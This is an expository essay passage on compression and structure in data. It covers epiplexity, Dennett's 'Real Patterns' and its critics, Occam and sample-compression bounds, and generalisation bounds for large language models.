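Comparing text with images may help explain why training on text seems to help with a wider range of other tasks. Finzi and colleagues used requential coding on 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Epiplexity made up a tiny fraction of the total information in each case. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then the images, although the images had the most total information. Over 99% of the information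 in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel brightness.

For larger datasets, the paper uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many networks. The part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D usually has the form (D₀/D)^β, where D₀ and β are constants for the type of data. With unlimited computation, prequential epiplexity is the area under this curve and above its final value, which is β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × M^(1−β) for a dataset of M tokens. The result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

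With the paper's constants for text, β = 0.285 and D₀ = 1.49 billion, a trillion tokens have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes), which is about 3% of their total information. A trillion pixels from 32×32 images have an epiplexity of about 5 billion bits.

The figure for images depends heavily on how they are represented. If each token stands for a small patch of an image instead of a single pixel, the formula gives about 14 billion bits for a trillion tokens. The comparison also uses the same number of tokens for text and images, but a text token here is a word or part of a word, so a trillion of them represent a very different amount of material from a trillion pixels or patches. The ranking is plausible, since text is far above images under either representation, but the size of the gap means little on its own.

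### Objections to the measure

Epiplexity depends on the programming language, just as K does. Changing the language might add or remove a few hundred bits, which matters little for a dataset with gigabytes of structure but can matter a lot when two very different models have nearly the same total. For example, suppose a source always outputs the same million coin flips, repeated ten times. One program stores the million bits and has no data part. Another takes about 100 bits and describes the file only as ten copies of an unknown block, which leaves a data part of a million bits. The totals are almost equal, so a small change to the language could move the epiplexity from 100 bits to a million.

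The same problem affects the prequential estimates. A short program can contain an untrained network and its training recipe, and train the network on the data while encoding them. Its total code length is the same as that of the corresponding two-part code, but nearly all of the bits are in the data part. The definition breaks ties by choosing the shortest program, so the epiplexity would be close to zero. Requential coding usually describes the trained network in several times fewer bits than prequential coding, which can make the total shorter when the trained network is in the model part. It therefore provides better evidence that the structure belongs in the model.

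Even an explicit code doesn't bound epiplexity. The total length of any two-part code that runs within the time limit is an upper bound on the lowest possible total, but the best program might have a longer or shorter model part than the one the researchers found. With the networks that wrote out intermediate rows, for example, the better code had a much smaller model part.

Researchers must also choose the budget, and no value is correct for every purpose. Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise with computation for most natural data, but it can also fall, as it does for rule 54. They suggest that an observer with a vastly larger budget might find much simpler programs for natural data too, such as a simulation of the physics that produced it. A ranking of datasets therefore applies only to observers with roughly the budget that the researchers used.

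The paper also cautions that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model has learned, not what that structure is about. An extreme case is the key of a pseudorandom function, which is useless for any other source.

The most practical evidence of a link comes from Adaptive Data Optimization, an existing method that favours the parts of a training set on which the loss is falling fastest. A network of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 125 billion tokens chosen this way did better on seven tasks than one trained on an ordinary sample, and it was better at predicting text from two other collections. The estimated epiplexity of its training data was also higher. However, choosing data on which the loss is falling fast tends to increase an estimate based on the area under the loss curve, so this comparison can't show that the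 extra epiplexity caused the improvement.

### Predicting further progress

Epiplexity measures the structure in the best model within a computational budget. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask the related question of when it is worth using more computation to look for further structure. They define how interesting an object is by the compression progress a learner can expect from more computation. Pure noise is uninteresting by this standard, however surprising it is, because more computation won't shorten its description.

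They use the curve of model size against set size described above. Suppose we know the curve for models of up to t bits, and the last drop in total description length was at m bits. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the probability of another drop is about 2^−(t−m), multiplied or divided by at most a fixed power of the string's length. A long stretch without a drop therefore makes another one very unlikely, however large the earlier drops were.

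The expected progress depends on the assumed distribution of strings. If strings come from random programs instead of random bits, the chance of another drop still falls exponentially, but the expected progress is larger by a factor of about g(g − 1)/4, where g is the shortest total description length found so far minus t. For a g of 1,000 bits, the factor is about 250,000. If the distribution also penalises running time, the expected progress is practically zero.

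An unspecified power of the string's length makes these results imprecise. For a million-bit string, it can outweigh a gap of 20 bits or more since the last drop. The theory also converts model size into the longest time that any halting program of that size can run. This time grows faster than any computable function, so the theorems have little bearing on realistic time budgets. The paper reports the same trends in experiments with three simple computing systems.

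### Structure that appears when parts are combined

Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, measure how structure builds up from components. They find the best two-part description of each component and of the whole, and keep only the model from each description. The novel structure in the whole is the number of bits needed to describe its model given the models of the components.

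The main example is computer code. Suppose two pieces of a program each contain the same block of instructions once. Turning the block into a reusable function wouldn't shorten either piece alone, but it would shorten the combined program. The function is new structure that appears only in the whole. If the two pieces already used the same library of functions, or had nothing in common, combining them would add almost no new structure.

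Splitting file A in half gives almost no novel structure, because one model serves both halves and the whole. Splitting file E in half also gives almost none. But suppose the second half of E were a copy of the first. If any program can be a model, a short program can copy the first half, and the novel structure is perhaps 100 bits. If the model must be a list of reusable sequences, it has to contain the repeated half, and the novel structure is about 500,000 bits. The amount of novel structure therefore depends on the permitted models, as epiplexity does.

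The definition has no time limit, so nobody can compute it exactly. In practice, Elmoznino and colleagues use a fast procedure that looks for repeated sequences and builds a grammar, a list of sequences that can contain other sequences on the list. They evolved some strings of 128 symbols to have novel structure at five scales, from groups of eight symbols to the whole string, and others simply to have as much structure as possible. Over ten runs of each, the first group's grammars had more levels of nesting, despite having fewer rules and symbols. The score reflects only repetition the procedure can find, so a string whose pattern was as well hidden as file D's would score no better than coin flips.

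## Whether a pattern that nobody can find is real

Epiplexity counts the key of a pseudorandom function as structure, although no efficient learner could extract that key from the data. Someone might object that a pattern nobody can find is not a pattern. Philosophers have debated a version of this objection since Daniel Dennett proposed compression as the test of whether a pattern is real.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asked whether beliefs exist. He compared them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a part of the object, but physicists use it in accurate calculations. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he had ever lost, which is defined just as exactly but has no use. Attributing beliefs to people helps us predict what they will do, which is possible only if there is some pattern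 to exploit. Dennett therefore asked what makes a pattern real.

### Dennett's criterion

According to Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", takes fewer bits than the bit map, which is the plain record of every bit. The description also has to belong to a general system. The name "F" is a very short description of a picture, but a system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures' bit maps.

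Dennett's illustration is a set of six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which makes five black bars. It also flipped 1% of the dots as noise in one picture, 10% in another, 25% in two more, and 33% and 50% in the last two. He suggests describing a picture by stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions. Stating a position among 900 dots takes about 10 bits, so as the noise increases, the list soon becomes longer than the bit map. Arithmetic coding, which uses only the noise rate, does better.

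| Noise | Flipped dots | List of positions (bits) | Arithmetic code (bits) | Bit map (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 900 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 900 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 900 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 | 900 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 900 |

The rule for the bars takes extra bits. If it takes 100 bits, as the program for file A does in the earlier estimates, the description of the picture with 33% noise is longer than its bit map. Dennett counts the bars in that picture as a pattern, but whether they pass his test depends on the programming language. A larger picture with the same noise would pass easily, because the saving grows with the number of dots while the rule stays the same length.

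Real compressors show the same gradual decline. Geometry Matters reproduces a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse with six images of a checkerboard, each 65 KB uncompressed. As he added noise, the compressed size rose from 1 KB to 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally 65 KB.

The same program produced the picture with 50% noise, but Dennett denies that the bars are a pattern in it, because mentioning them would only lengthen the description. However, his noise was pseudorandom, and he notes in a footnote that a computer's random number generator is a short program. If the generator, its seed and the rule for the bars together fit into fewer than 900 bits, then by his criterion the exact arrangement of the dots is a pattern, even though nobody could see it by looking.

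He accepts that observers differ in which patterns they notice. Expert chess players can memorise a position from a real game at a glance but are much worse with randomly placed pieces. He also claims that the bars in the picture with 10% noise would be very hard to detect if we wrote its bits as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four bits. This example doesn't work, because about half of the digits would be F or 0, compared with one in eight in a random sequence. But file D shows that his general point is right, since some patterns are invisible in every format an efficient observer could try.

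### Accepting errors to save computation

Dennett also considers patterns that fit the data only approximately. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using the bars alone, and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Both can make money if they allow for their error rates when they accept odds. Jones might make more, because his predictions take less work and he can place more bets. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. Which one to use depends on how dangerous errors are and how much computation the observer can do.

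His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" has five cells and moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict large parts of the grid without applying the rule to each cell. These predictions sometimes fail because stray debris can break up a glider.

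In principle, someone could build a chess computer from such parts. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10^13 cells, enough to fill a screen 3 km wide at one cell per millimetre. He describes two ways to predict the chess computer's next move. One is to calculate a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, which is about 10^18 updates and would take some 30 years at a billion per second. The other is to work out White's best move. An observer who knows that the grid is playing chess can make a good guess this way within minutes, but will be wrong if the program plays badly or debris damages the machine.

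In this example, predicting the next move as a chess move saves computation, whereas Dennett's criterion is about saving bits. The prediction saves very few bits because the rule and the starting grid already completely describe everything that happens later. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman also explains Dennett's patterns partly by how much less computation a high-level description takes. Dennett's criterion sets no limit on the computation used to find or run a description.

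### Files C and D under the criterion

File D passes easily, even though nobody can find the seed, because the generator's code and the seed together are about 1% of the size of the bit map.

Yet in the same essay Dennett says there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern", because a pattern is by definition something that an observer might recognise. The two remarks are compatible if "might" covers every possible observer. Whoever chose the seed can recognise file D at once, and anyone else who knows the generator lacks only 256 bits. An observer would need a stored copy of about a million bits to recognise a typical file E in the same way. The difference between the files is therefore real, even though no efficient test can detect it from the files alone.

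Dennett's other test is whether someone could profit from betting on a pattern, which he uses to distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, since nobody has ever become rich by betting on astrological patterns. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) treats economical description and successful prediction as two separate criteria in Dennett's essay, and file D shows why they need separating. If the generator is sound, no efficient gambler without the seed can expect more than a negligible profit on the file's bits, while a gambler with the seed would win every bet.

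File C was in a similar position before anyone knew about pi. A short program for its digits was possible, but no one could have written it or used it to bet on the next digit. Dennett says that patterns only other creatures could perceive would be "there all along", and the same is true of the pattern in file C. Mathematicians found pi by studying circles, not by searching for programs that print a given string of digits, so the length of a blind search, 2^1,040 steps, is a poor guide to whether people could discover the pattern. The seed of file D was an arbitrary choice, so no such study would lead to it.

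### Ladyman and Ross's revision

Dennett's criterion establishes that a dataset contains some pattern, but not which descriptions count as patterns in it. James Ladyman and Don Ross offered a more detailed definition in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), and Suñé and Martínez quote and explain the definition in *Real patterns and indispensability*. Under this definition, a real pattern must be projectible, that is, usable for calculating unobserved cases. It must also carry information about some data in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map. Finally, it must not be redundant, meaning that no physically possible device could calculate the same data from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

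Ladyman and Ross add that a pattern is real only if it is projectible from a perspective that physics allows someone to occupy. The short program for x_n, the string discussed in the section on decompression, makes x_n patterned by Dennett's criterion but not by theirs. For n = 1,000,000, the program would run for more than 2^1,000,000 steps, which no physical device could complete.

File D still counts as having a pattern, because a device containing the generator and the seed could exist and could also calculate further bits that nobody has seen. The definition limits the computation used to produce the data from a pattern, not the search for the pattern. If we also required an observer to find the pattern from the file alone, file D would not count as having one, and neither would file C for anyone who had not heard of pi.

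| String | A shorter description exists (Dennett) | A possible device could use it (Ladyman and Ross) | An efficient observer could find it from the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, before anyone knew about pi | Yes | Yes | Only after learning about pi |
| D | Yes | Yes, with the seed | No, if the generator is sound |
| x_n, for n = 1,000,000 | Yes | No | No |
| E | Almost certainly not | – | – |

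The condition on logical depth is harder to apply. If it means the time needed to rebuild the data from the encoding, file C fails, because calculating the digits takes about 10^12 steps while copying the bit map takes about a million. If it means the depth of the encoding itself, file C passes, because a program close to the shortest possible length is nearly incompressible and therefore shallow. Suñé and Martínez avoid the problem by using Kolmogorov complexity instead.

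They then show that even this simplified version allows redundant patterns. In their example, the dataset is two copies of a random 600 MB string, which is divided into three parts of 200 MB each. The first part on its own is a real pattern, because anyone who has it needs only about 400 MB more to rebuild the whole dataset. Now add 200 MB of unrelated noise to that part. The longer string still passes, because it carries the same information about the dataset as the first part, and no string shorter than 600 MB could make it redundant by generating the dataset on its own.

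Suñé and Martínez call a pattern dispensable if a simpler one provides all of its information about the data. In symbols, Q is dispensable for a dataset X if there is a P such that K(X|P, Q) = K(X|P) and K(P) < K(Q). A pattern is real if it carries information about some dataset and isn't dispensable for it. This definition excludes the noisy string but keeps partial patterns, such as the regions of DNA where the bases C and G often occur next to each other. Geneticists study these regions even though knowing where they are doesn't reveal the whole genome.

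However, K puts no limit on running time, so the short program for x_n counts as a real pattern again. Suñé and Martínez also acknowledge that any random string counts as real for a dataset made of two copies of it. Their definition is interesting only for datasets that come from actual research, and they leave open exactly which datasets qualify.

In a more recent chapter, Ladyman adds the requirement that real objects show up in more than one kind of data. For example, some sceptics accepted atoms only after several independent methods had given the same value for Avogadro's number. He considers the Game of Life misleading in this respect, because the grid is the only place anyone can identify a glider. Pi meets the requirement because it appears in many unrelated calculations, but the seed of file D doesn't unless its owner has used it elsewhere.

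### Whether reality can depend on a budget

A criterion that also limited the search for patterns would more closely match what observers can learn. The main objection is that whether a pattern is real would then depend on who is looking. File C would have gained a pattern when somebody discovered pi, and file D would gain one if somebody published the seed, although neither file would have changed.

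Critics have made a similar complaint about Dennett. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* argues that he makes facts about compressibility depend on the observer's interests and so returns to instrumentalism, the view that patterns are only useful tools. McAllister insists that a test of reality must not depend on anyone's choices. His example is a rule that counts only patterns with less than 10% noise as real, which would turn a convention into a claim about what exists. The same objection applies to a limit of 10^13 steps, since the data give no reason to choose it over 10^14.

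Referring to physically possible devices lets physics set the limit, so nobody has to choose an arbitrary number. McAllister objects that this assumes part of the answer, because current physics already makes claims about which structures exist. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to identify the real patterns before relying on any science, but less so for Ladyman and Ross, who want to work out what exists from the science we already have.

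One reply to the objection is that a fact can be relative to a computational limit without depending on anyone's opinion. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, and both boiling points are facts about water. Similarly, "no program of 20,000 bits or fewer prints this file within 10^9 steps" is either true or false of a given file. Ladyman makes a similar point about scale, using the example of the gas laws, which describe real patterns in a gas's behaviour but don't apply to a few particles in a vast container.

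The statement can also specify background knowledge. The pattern in file D is easy to find given the seed and infeasible to find without it, whether or not anyone has published the seed. Publication would only give the seed to more people. This answers the objection that a budget makes patterns subjective, but whether a pattern is real still has a different answer for each budget.

A second reply keeps Dennett's criterion for whether a pattern exists and uses the budget only to say who can use the pattern as evidence. This explains file D more naturally. The file has a short description, but an efficient observer without the seed can't find it and should make the same predictions as for coin flips. If the owner reveals the seed, the observer learns of a pattern that was already there.

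McAllister's theory of evidence makes this separation harder. He argues that any distinction between structures in the world must correspond to a detectable difference in the data. One of his examples is Einstein, who rejected the idea that moving a magnet and moving a conductor produce two different kinds of electromagnetic induction, because the measurements were the same. But files D and E have different causes, and no efficient test can tell them apart. Someone who has the seed can still prove the difference by showing that the generator reproduces file D exactly. An observer's failure to detect a difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none, unless the observer could have run every relevant test.

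How much the hidden seed matters also depends on the observer's purpose. The Bactra Review's review of *Brainchildren*, a later collection of Dennett's essays, points out that Dennett deals with single signals. Reproducing the statistics of a source is easier, and a random source then has a very short description, because coin tossing can be modelled by tossing a coin. Coin flips will therefore serve just as well as the generator for anyone who has limited computing time and only wants more files like D.

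### Whether scientific data can be compressed at all

Dennett's criterion would be of little use to science if real measurements never compressed. James McAllister's *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003) argues that empirical datasets are incompressible, because each data point depends partly on perturbations that follow no pattern. This contradicts the view, often expressed by philosophers before him, that scientific laws are compressed versions of the data.

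Twardy, Gardner and Dowe replied that he was mistaken, and offered theoretical arguments and evidence from real data. They used minimum message length inference, which gives each theory H a prior probability P(H) and chooses the theory with the shortest two-part code. The code takes log₂(1/P(H)) bits for the theory and log₂(1/P(D|H)) bits for the data D. By Bayes' theorem, the theory with the shortest code is the most probable given the data.

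Twardy, Gardner and Dowe are right about compressibility. Perturbations in every data point limit how short a description can be, but that limit can be far below the length of the data. Suppose a thousand instrument readings take 16 bits each, and a law narrows each reading down to 16 equally likely values. The perturbations then take 4 bits per reading. If the law takes 500 bits, the total is 4,500 bits instead of 16,000, even though nobody can predict any reading exactly. Chance also affects every bit of File B, which still shrinks by more than half. Suñé and Martínez point out that lossless formats for photographs and sound recordings are also evidence against McAllister's claim.

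McAllister answered his critics in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005). In his 2026 chapter, he accepts that a formula plus a list of discrepancies is typically shorter than the raw data if the formula accounts for much of the variation. He also observes that subtracting a simple pattern leaves a remainder about as complex as the original. This is true of the instrument readings, whose Kolmogorov complexity is about 4,500 bits before subtraction and 4,000 after. But the readings are still compressible, because both figures are far below 16,000 bits.

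In the 2026 chapter, McAllister argues instead that compression can't separate real patterns from spurious ones. Measurements of sea level, for example, contain several patterns with different causes. The sea surface is about 20 km higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, and about 150 m higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies. It is also about 0.2 m higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of local factors such as currents. Which pattern compresses a dataset best depends on what else affects the measurements, so an experimenter could change those other causes to make a spurious pattern compress the data better than one with a genuine cause.

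This shows that the best compression doesn't always identify a cause. It is a weaker objection to Dennett's criterion, which concerns patterns in particular data and allows several in the same dataset. He accepts that enough noise can remove the bars from a picture, even though the program that makes the picture prints the bars before adding the noise.

McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. We can write any dataset as the sum of any pattern and a suitable remainder, and he argues that since the world causes the whole dataset, something in the world must cause each part. But being able to divide a dataset into parts doesn't mean that each part has its own cause. We can write file E as the digits of pi plus a list of the positions where the coin flips differ from them, yet nothing about the coin corresponds to the digits of pi. The list takes about a million bits, so mentioning pi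 only makes the description longer, and it doesn't help anyone predict the next flip.

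## What the theorems linking compression to generalisation say

A pattern in past data helps with prediction only if it also holds for new cases. Learning theorists have proved that a rule with a short description is unlikely to fit many past cases by chance. Their basic result is the Occam bound, which limits a rule's generalisation gap.

### Deriving the Occam bound

Suppose someone writes down a rule before seeing any data and then tests it on m independent examples. Its error on those examples (the measured error) is probably close to its error on new cases from the same source (the true error), just as a poll of m people is probably close to the opinion of the whole population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). With 10,000 examples, the probability that the true error is higher by 2 percentage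 points or more is at most e^−8, or about 1 in 3,000.

A learner chooses its rule after seeing the examples, which makes a lucky fit more likely. Among a million rules that guess at random, about one will label 20 out of 20 examples correctly, but it will still be wrong about half the time on new cases. We therefore need a guarantee that holds for every rule at once.

To get one, we choose a prefix code for rules and a total probability of failure d, such as 0.05. We allow each rule of L bits a share d × 2^−L of that probability. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most d. For each rule we then set e^(−2mt²) equal to its share and solve for t:

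t = √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m).

With probability at least 1 − d, no rule has a gap larger than its own t, so the bound holds for whichever rule the learner picks, however it chooses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) also gives a more general form of the bound. The shares can follow any probabilities P that we assign to the rules in advance, and ln(1/P) then replaces L ln 2.

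Rules that make no errors on the examples have a tighter bound. If a rule's true error is more than ε, it gets each example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to the rule's share gives

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves the bound in this form. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published an earlier version in 1987, which counts the rules a learner could output instead of weighting them by length. As Goldberg and colleagues restate it, a learner that always finds a rule consistent with its examples needs (ln N + ln(1/d))/ε examples to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − d, where N is the number of possible rules. For rules that take 1,000 bits to specify, an error of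 at most 1% with 95% confidence requires about 70,000 examples.

The table gives both bounds for d = 0.05.

| Rule (bits) | Examples | Gap at most | Error at most, if no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1.86 | 6.9 |

The figures in the last row are useless because no error rate can exceed 1. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, we need about 35 examples per bit of the rule. If the rule makes no training errors, about 7 examples per bit are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

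### What the bound assumes

The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Suppose the lookup-table spam filter from the first section stores 10,000 messages. After seeing the messages, its designer could invent a code in which this table has a one-bit codeword. The formula would then put the gap at no more than 1.4 percentage points, but the true gap is about 50. We can still choose among several codes after seeing the data if we fixed them all in advance and count the choice as part of the description, which adds 10 bits for a choice among 1,024 codes.

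The examples must also be independent draws from one distribution, and the new cases must come from the same distribution. Ten thousand copies of a message are no more informative than one, but the formula would count them as 10,000 examples. If the distribution changes, a short rule that fits the examples can still fail on new cases. In a file of 500,000 zeros followed by 500,000 ones, the rule "always predict 0" is very short and makes no errors on the first half, but it is wrong about every bit of the second.

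Finally, L is the length of a rule that predicts the labels, not the size of the compressed data. Suppose each of 10,000 examples is a string of 1,000 random bits, labelled with a copy of its first bit. The whole dataset has about 10 million bits, and no compressor can be expected to save more than about 0.1% of them, but a very short rule predicts every label. Now suppose each string is instead a random 20-bit number with 980 zeros in front of it, and its label is a coin flip. This dataset shrinks to about 2% of its size, but no rule can predict the label of a new string better than chance.

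### The five files

The bounds require independent examples, so they don't apply to a test in which a learner fits a rule to the first half of one of the five files and predicts the second half. To make the examples independent, we show the learner the bits at 500,000 random positions, with repeats allowed, and it then predicts the bit at another random position. The table applies the bounds to one rule for each file, using the earlier estimates of program length and d = 0.05.

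| File | Rule | Length (bits) | Training error | Error on new positions at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 01 repeated | Alternate 0 and 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.014% |
| B: 10% ones | Always predict 0 | 100 | 10% | 10.9% |
| C: digits of pi | Calculate pi | 1,000 | 0 | 0.14% |
| D: generator output | Run the generator on the seed | 10,256 | 0 | 1.4% |
| E: coin flips | List the bits seen, with 0 elsewhere | 1,000,100 | 0 | No guarantee |

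The rule for file E fits the training positions perfectly because it memorises them. It would be wrong at about 30% of newly drawn positions, since about 61% of the file's positions would not have appeared in training and half of those hold a one. The rule for file D has a strong guarantee, but if the generator is sound, no efficient learner could find the rule without the seed.

### No limit on time, and no need for K

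The guarantee for file D is possible because the derivation doesn't depend on how long it takes to find or run a rule. Goldberg and colleagues give an example in which a learner can also work quickly. The rules take n yes-or-no inputs, add up a weight for each yes and compare the total with a threshold. Linear programming, a standard method, finds weights that fit the examples. There are at most about 2^(n²) different rules of this type, so specifying one takes about n² bits, however many digits the weights have. With 20 inputs, that is 400 bits, and 28,000 examples are enough for an error of at most 1%.

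The bound doesn't require the shortest description either. A longer description gives a larger t, so the guarantee is weaker but still true. The bound can therefore be used without knowing a rule's Kolmogorov complexity, K. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) starts from a bound that contains K and replaces K with the size of a compressed file, plus a small allowance for marking where the file ends.

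### Few rules or simple rules

In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but disputes a common reading that it proves simple rules generalise better. He argues that the proof works because there are few short programs, not because they are simple.

In one example, we list all possible rules in order and keep only those at position m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of training examples. With 10,000 training examples, this leaves 1,229 rules. If one of them fits every training example, its error on new cases is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Yet nearly all of these rules are enormous programs. The one for m = 7 is already about 2.3 million bits long.

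These particular programs are simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a small program could calculate the number from m and then run the rule with that number. But Shalizi points out that the argument would work just as well with a random set of numbers that has no such shortcut. He is right, because L is the length of a rule in whatever code we fixed beforehand, and a code can give 11-bit codewords to any 1,229 programs, however complex.

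However, a small gap is little use unless the training error is also low, and an arbitrary set of rules is unlikely to contain one that fits. If 1,229 rules assign two labels at random, the probability that any of them gets even 55% of 10,000 labels right is less than 1 in 10^18. Short programs are a better choice if the labels people care about often follow short rules, an empirical claim that needs evidence.

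Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in several tables of data and in two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For most of the tables and both collections, the labels took far fewer bits than random labels would, even after counting the bits for the compressed network. This is strong evidence that these labels are not random, but it covers only the datasets tested, and researchers tend to choose datasets that somebody expects to be predictable.

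Program length also has the advantage that if a program of c bits can decode another code, descriptions measured by program length are at most about c bits longer than under that code. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant for the same reason. The bound is weak if the other code is a list of arbitrary rules, because the decoder then has to contain the list, which makes c large.

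Together these points justify preferring short programs for prediction, but they rely on more than the theorem. Shalizi also objects that Occam's razor is traditionally about finding the truth. A model known to be false can predict better than the correct one if the correct one has too many parameters to estimate from the available data. The Occam bound concerns only prediction error, so it can't show that a short rule is true.

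### Sample compression

Some rules have no short description but depend on only a few of the training examples. Goldberg and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where a point is positive if it lies inside an unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. The learner keeps the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest positive examples and outputs the smallest rectangle that contains them. This rectangle contains every positive example and, because it lies inside the true rectangle, no negative ones.

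Specifying the sides of the learner's rectangle could take any number of digits. But someone who has the 10,000 training examples only needs to know which four determine the rectangle, and that takes about 49 bits.

The ordinary Occam bound doesn't apply, because it needs a code fixed before seeing the data, and this code uses four of the data points. In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a way around this. For any four fixed places in the list of examples, such as the 3rd, 70th, 812th and 9,001st, the rectangle those four examples produce doesn't depend on the other 9,996, so the others provide a fair test of it. Adding up the probabilities that a bad rectangle passes this test, over every choice of up to four places, gives an error of at most 0.37% with 95% confidence.

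Without time limits, a class of rules that assign one of two labels is PAC learnable exactly when this kind of compression can reduce every consistent set of examples, however large, to a bounded number of examples and extra bits. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved the harder direction, that learnability implies compression, in 2016. Their bound on the size of the reduced set is exponential in the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is still unknown whether a size proportional to the VC dimension is always enough.

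### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds cover learners that choose a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule. The learner fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the data and chooses another, the posterior, afterwards. These bounds replace L with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures in bits how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the posterior puts all its probability on one rule with a prior probability of 2^−L, the divergence is L bits, as in the Occam bound.

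A posterior spread over many good rules takes fewer bits than one concentrated on a single rule. Suppose the prior spreads one of a network's weights evenly over some range, and the network works equally well with that weight anywhere in one eighth of the range. If the posterior is spread evenly over that eighth, the weight contributes only log₂ 8 = 3 bits, although the computer may store it in 32. Goldblum and colleagues note that the PAC-Bayes framework can explain why tolerating noise in its weights helps a network. Research on language models often calls bounds on a single compressed model "PAC-Bayes", but these are essentially Occam bounds.

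### Bounds for large language models

A language model with a billion 16-bit weights can be described in 16 billion bits. At 35 examples per bit, the Occam bound would need more than 500 billion independent examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. Bounds for large networks were therefore usually vacuous, meaning that they guaranteed nothing better than random guessing. Researchers have tried to improve them by looking for shorter descriptions and for ways to count more data points.

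*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, covering models with up to about 800 million weights. Its method restricted training so that the learned changes to the weights were highly compressible, and treated each document as one data point. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), these compressed models produced ungrammatical text. That paper counted each token, rather than each document, as a data point and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights.

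Tokens in a document are not independent, so these bounds use inequalities for sequences in which each item can depend on the ones before it. The resulting guarantee is narrower, because it takes the contexts in the training text as given and limits the expected loss if the next token in each were drawn again. For the context "the cat sat on the", it covers other words that might have come next, but not contexts from new documents.

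In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) compress the final weights by rounding each one to a few bits. They consider models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Their bound also uses the variation in the loss from token to token. When this variation is small, the bound on the gap shrinks almost in proportion to the number of bits per token rather than to its square root, much as it does for rules with no training errors.

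In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, a model with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a generalisation gap of at most about 1.8 nats per token. If its training loss is about 2 nats, its loss is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats, which is as good as choosing at random among about 45 tokens. Choosing at random from the whole vocabulary gives about 11 nats. The guarantee applies to a slightly altered model, because they mix the original model's predictions with uniform guessing (with a weight of about a tenth in this example). This limits the loss, which could otherwise be arbitrarily large because a model might give almost no probability to the token that occurs.

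They then calculated the bound for the Pythia models, a public family with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, after rounding the weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because it performed badly after rounding. Among the rest, larger models had better bounds. With 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the description takes the same number of bits per token at every size. The improvement therefore came from lower training loss, less variation in the loss and smaller rounding errors.

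*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) compresses the training process instead of the weights, using requential coding, the teacher-and-student method from the section on structure and noise. The method needs close to 1 bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. In the formula from the 2025 paper, going from 4 bits to 1 lowers the bound on the gap from about 2.1 nats per token to about 0.7, not counting any loss of accuracy from compression. For models with around a billion weights, the method's bounds are better than those from a hypothetical 4-bit code that loses no accuracy. The bits needed per weight also fall as models grow, so the bound on the gap does too.

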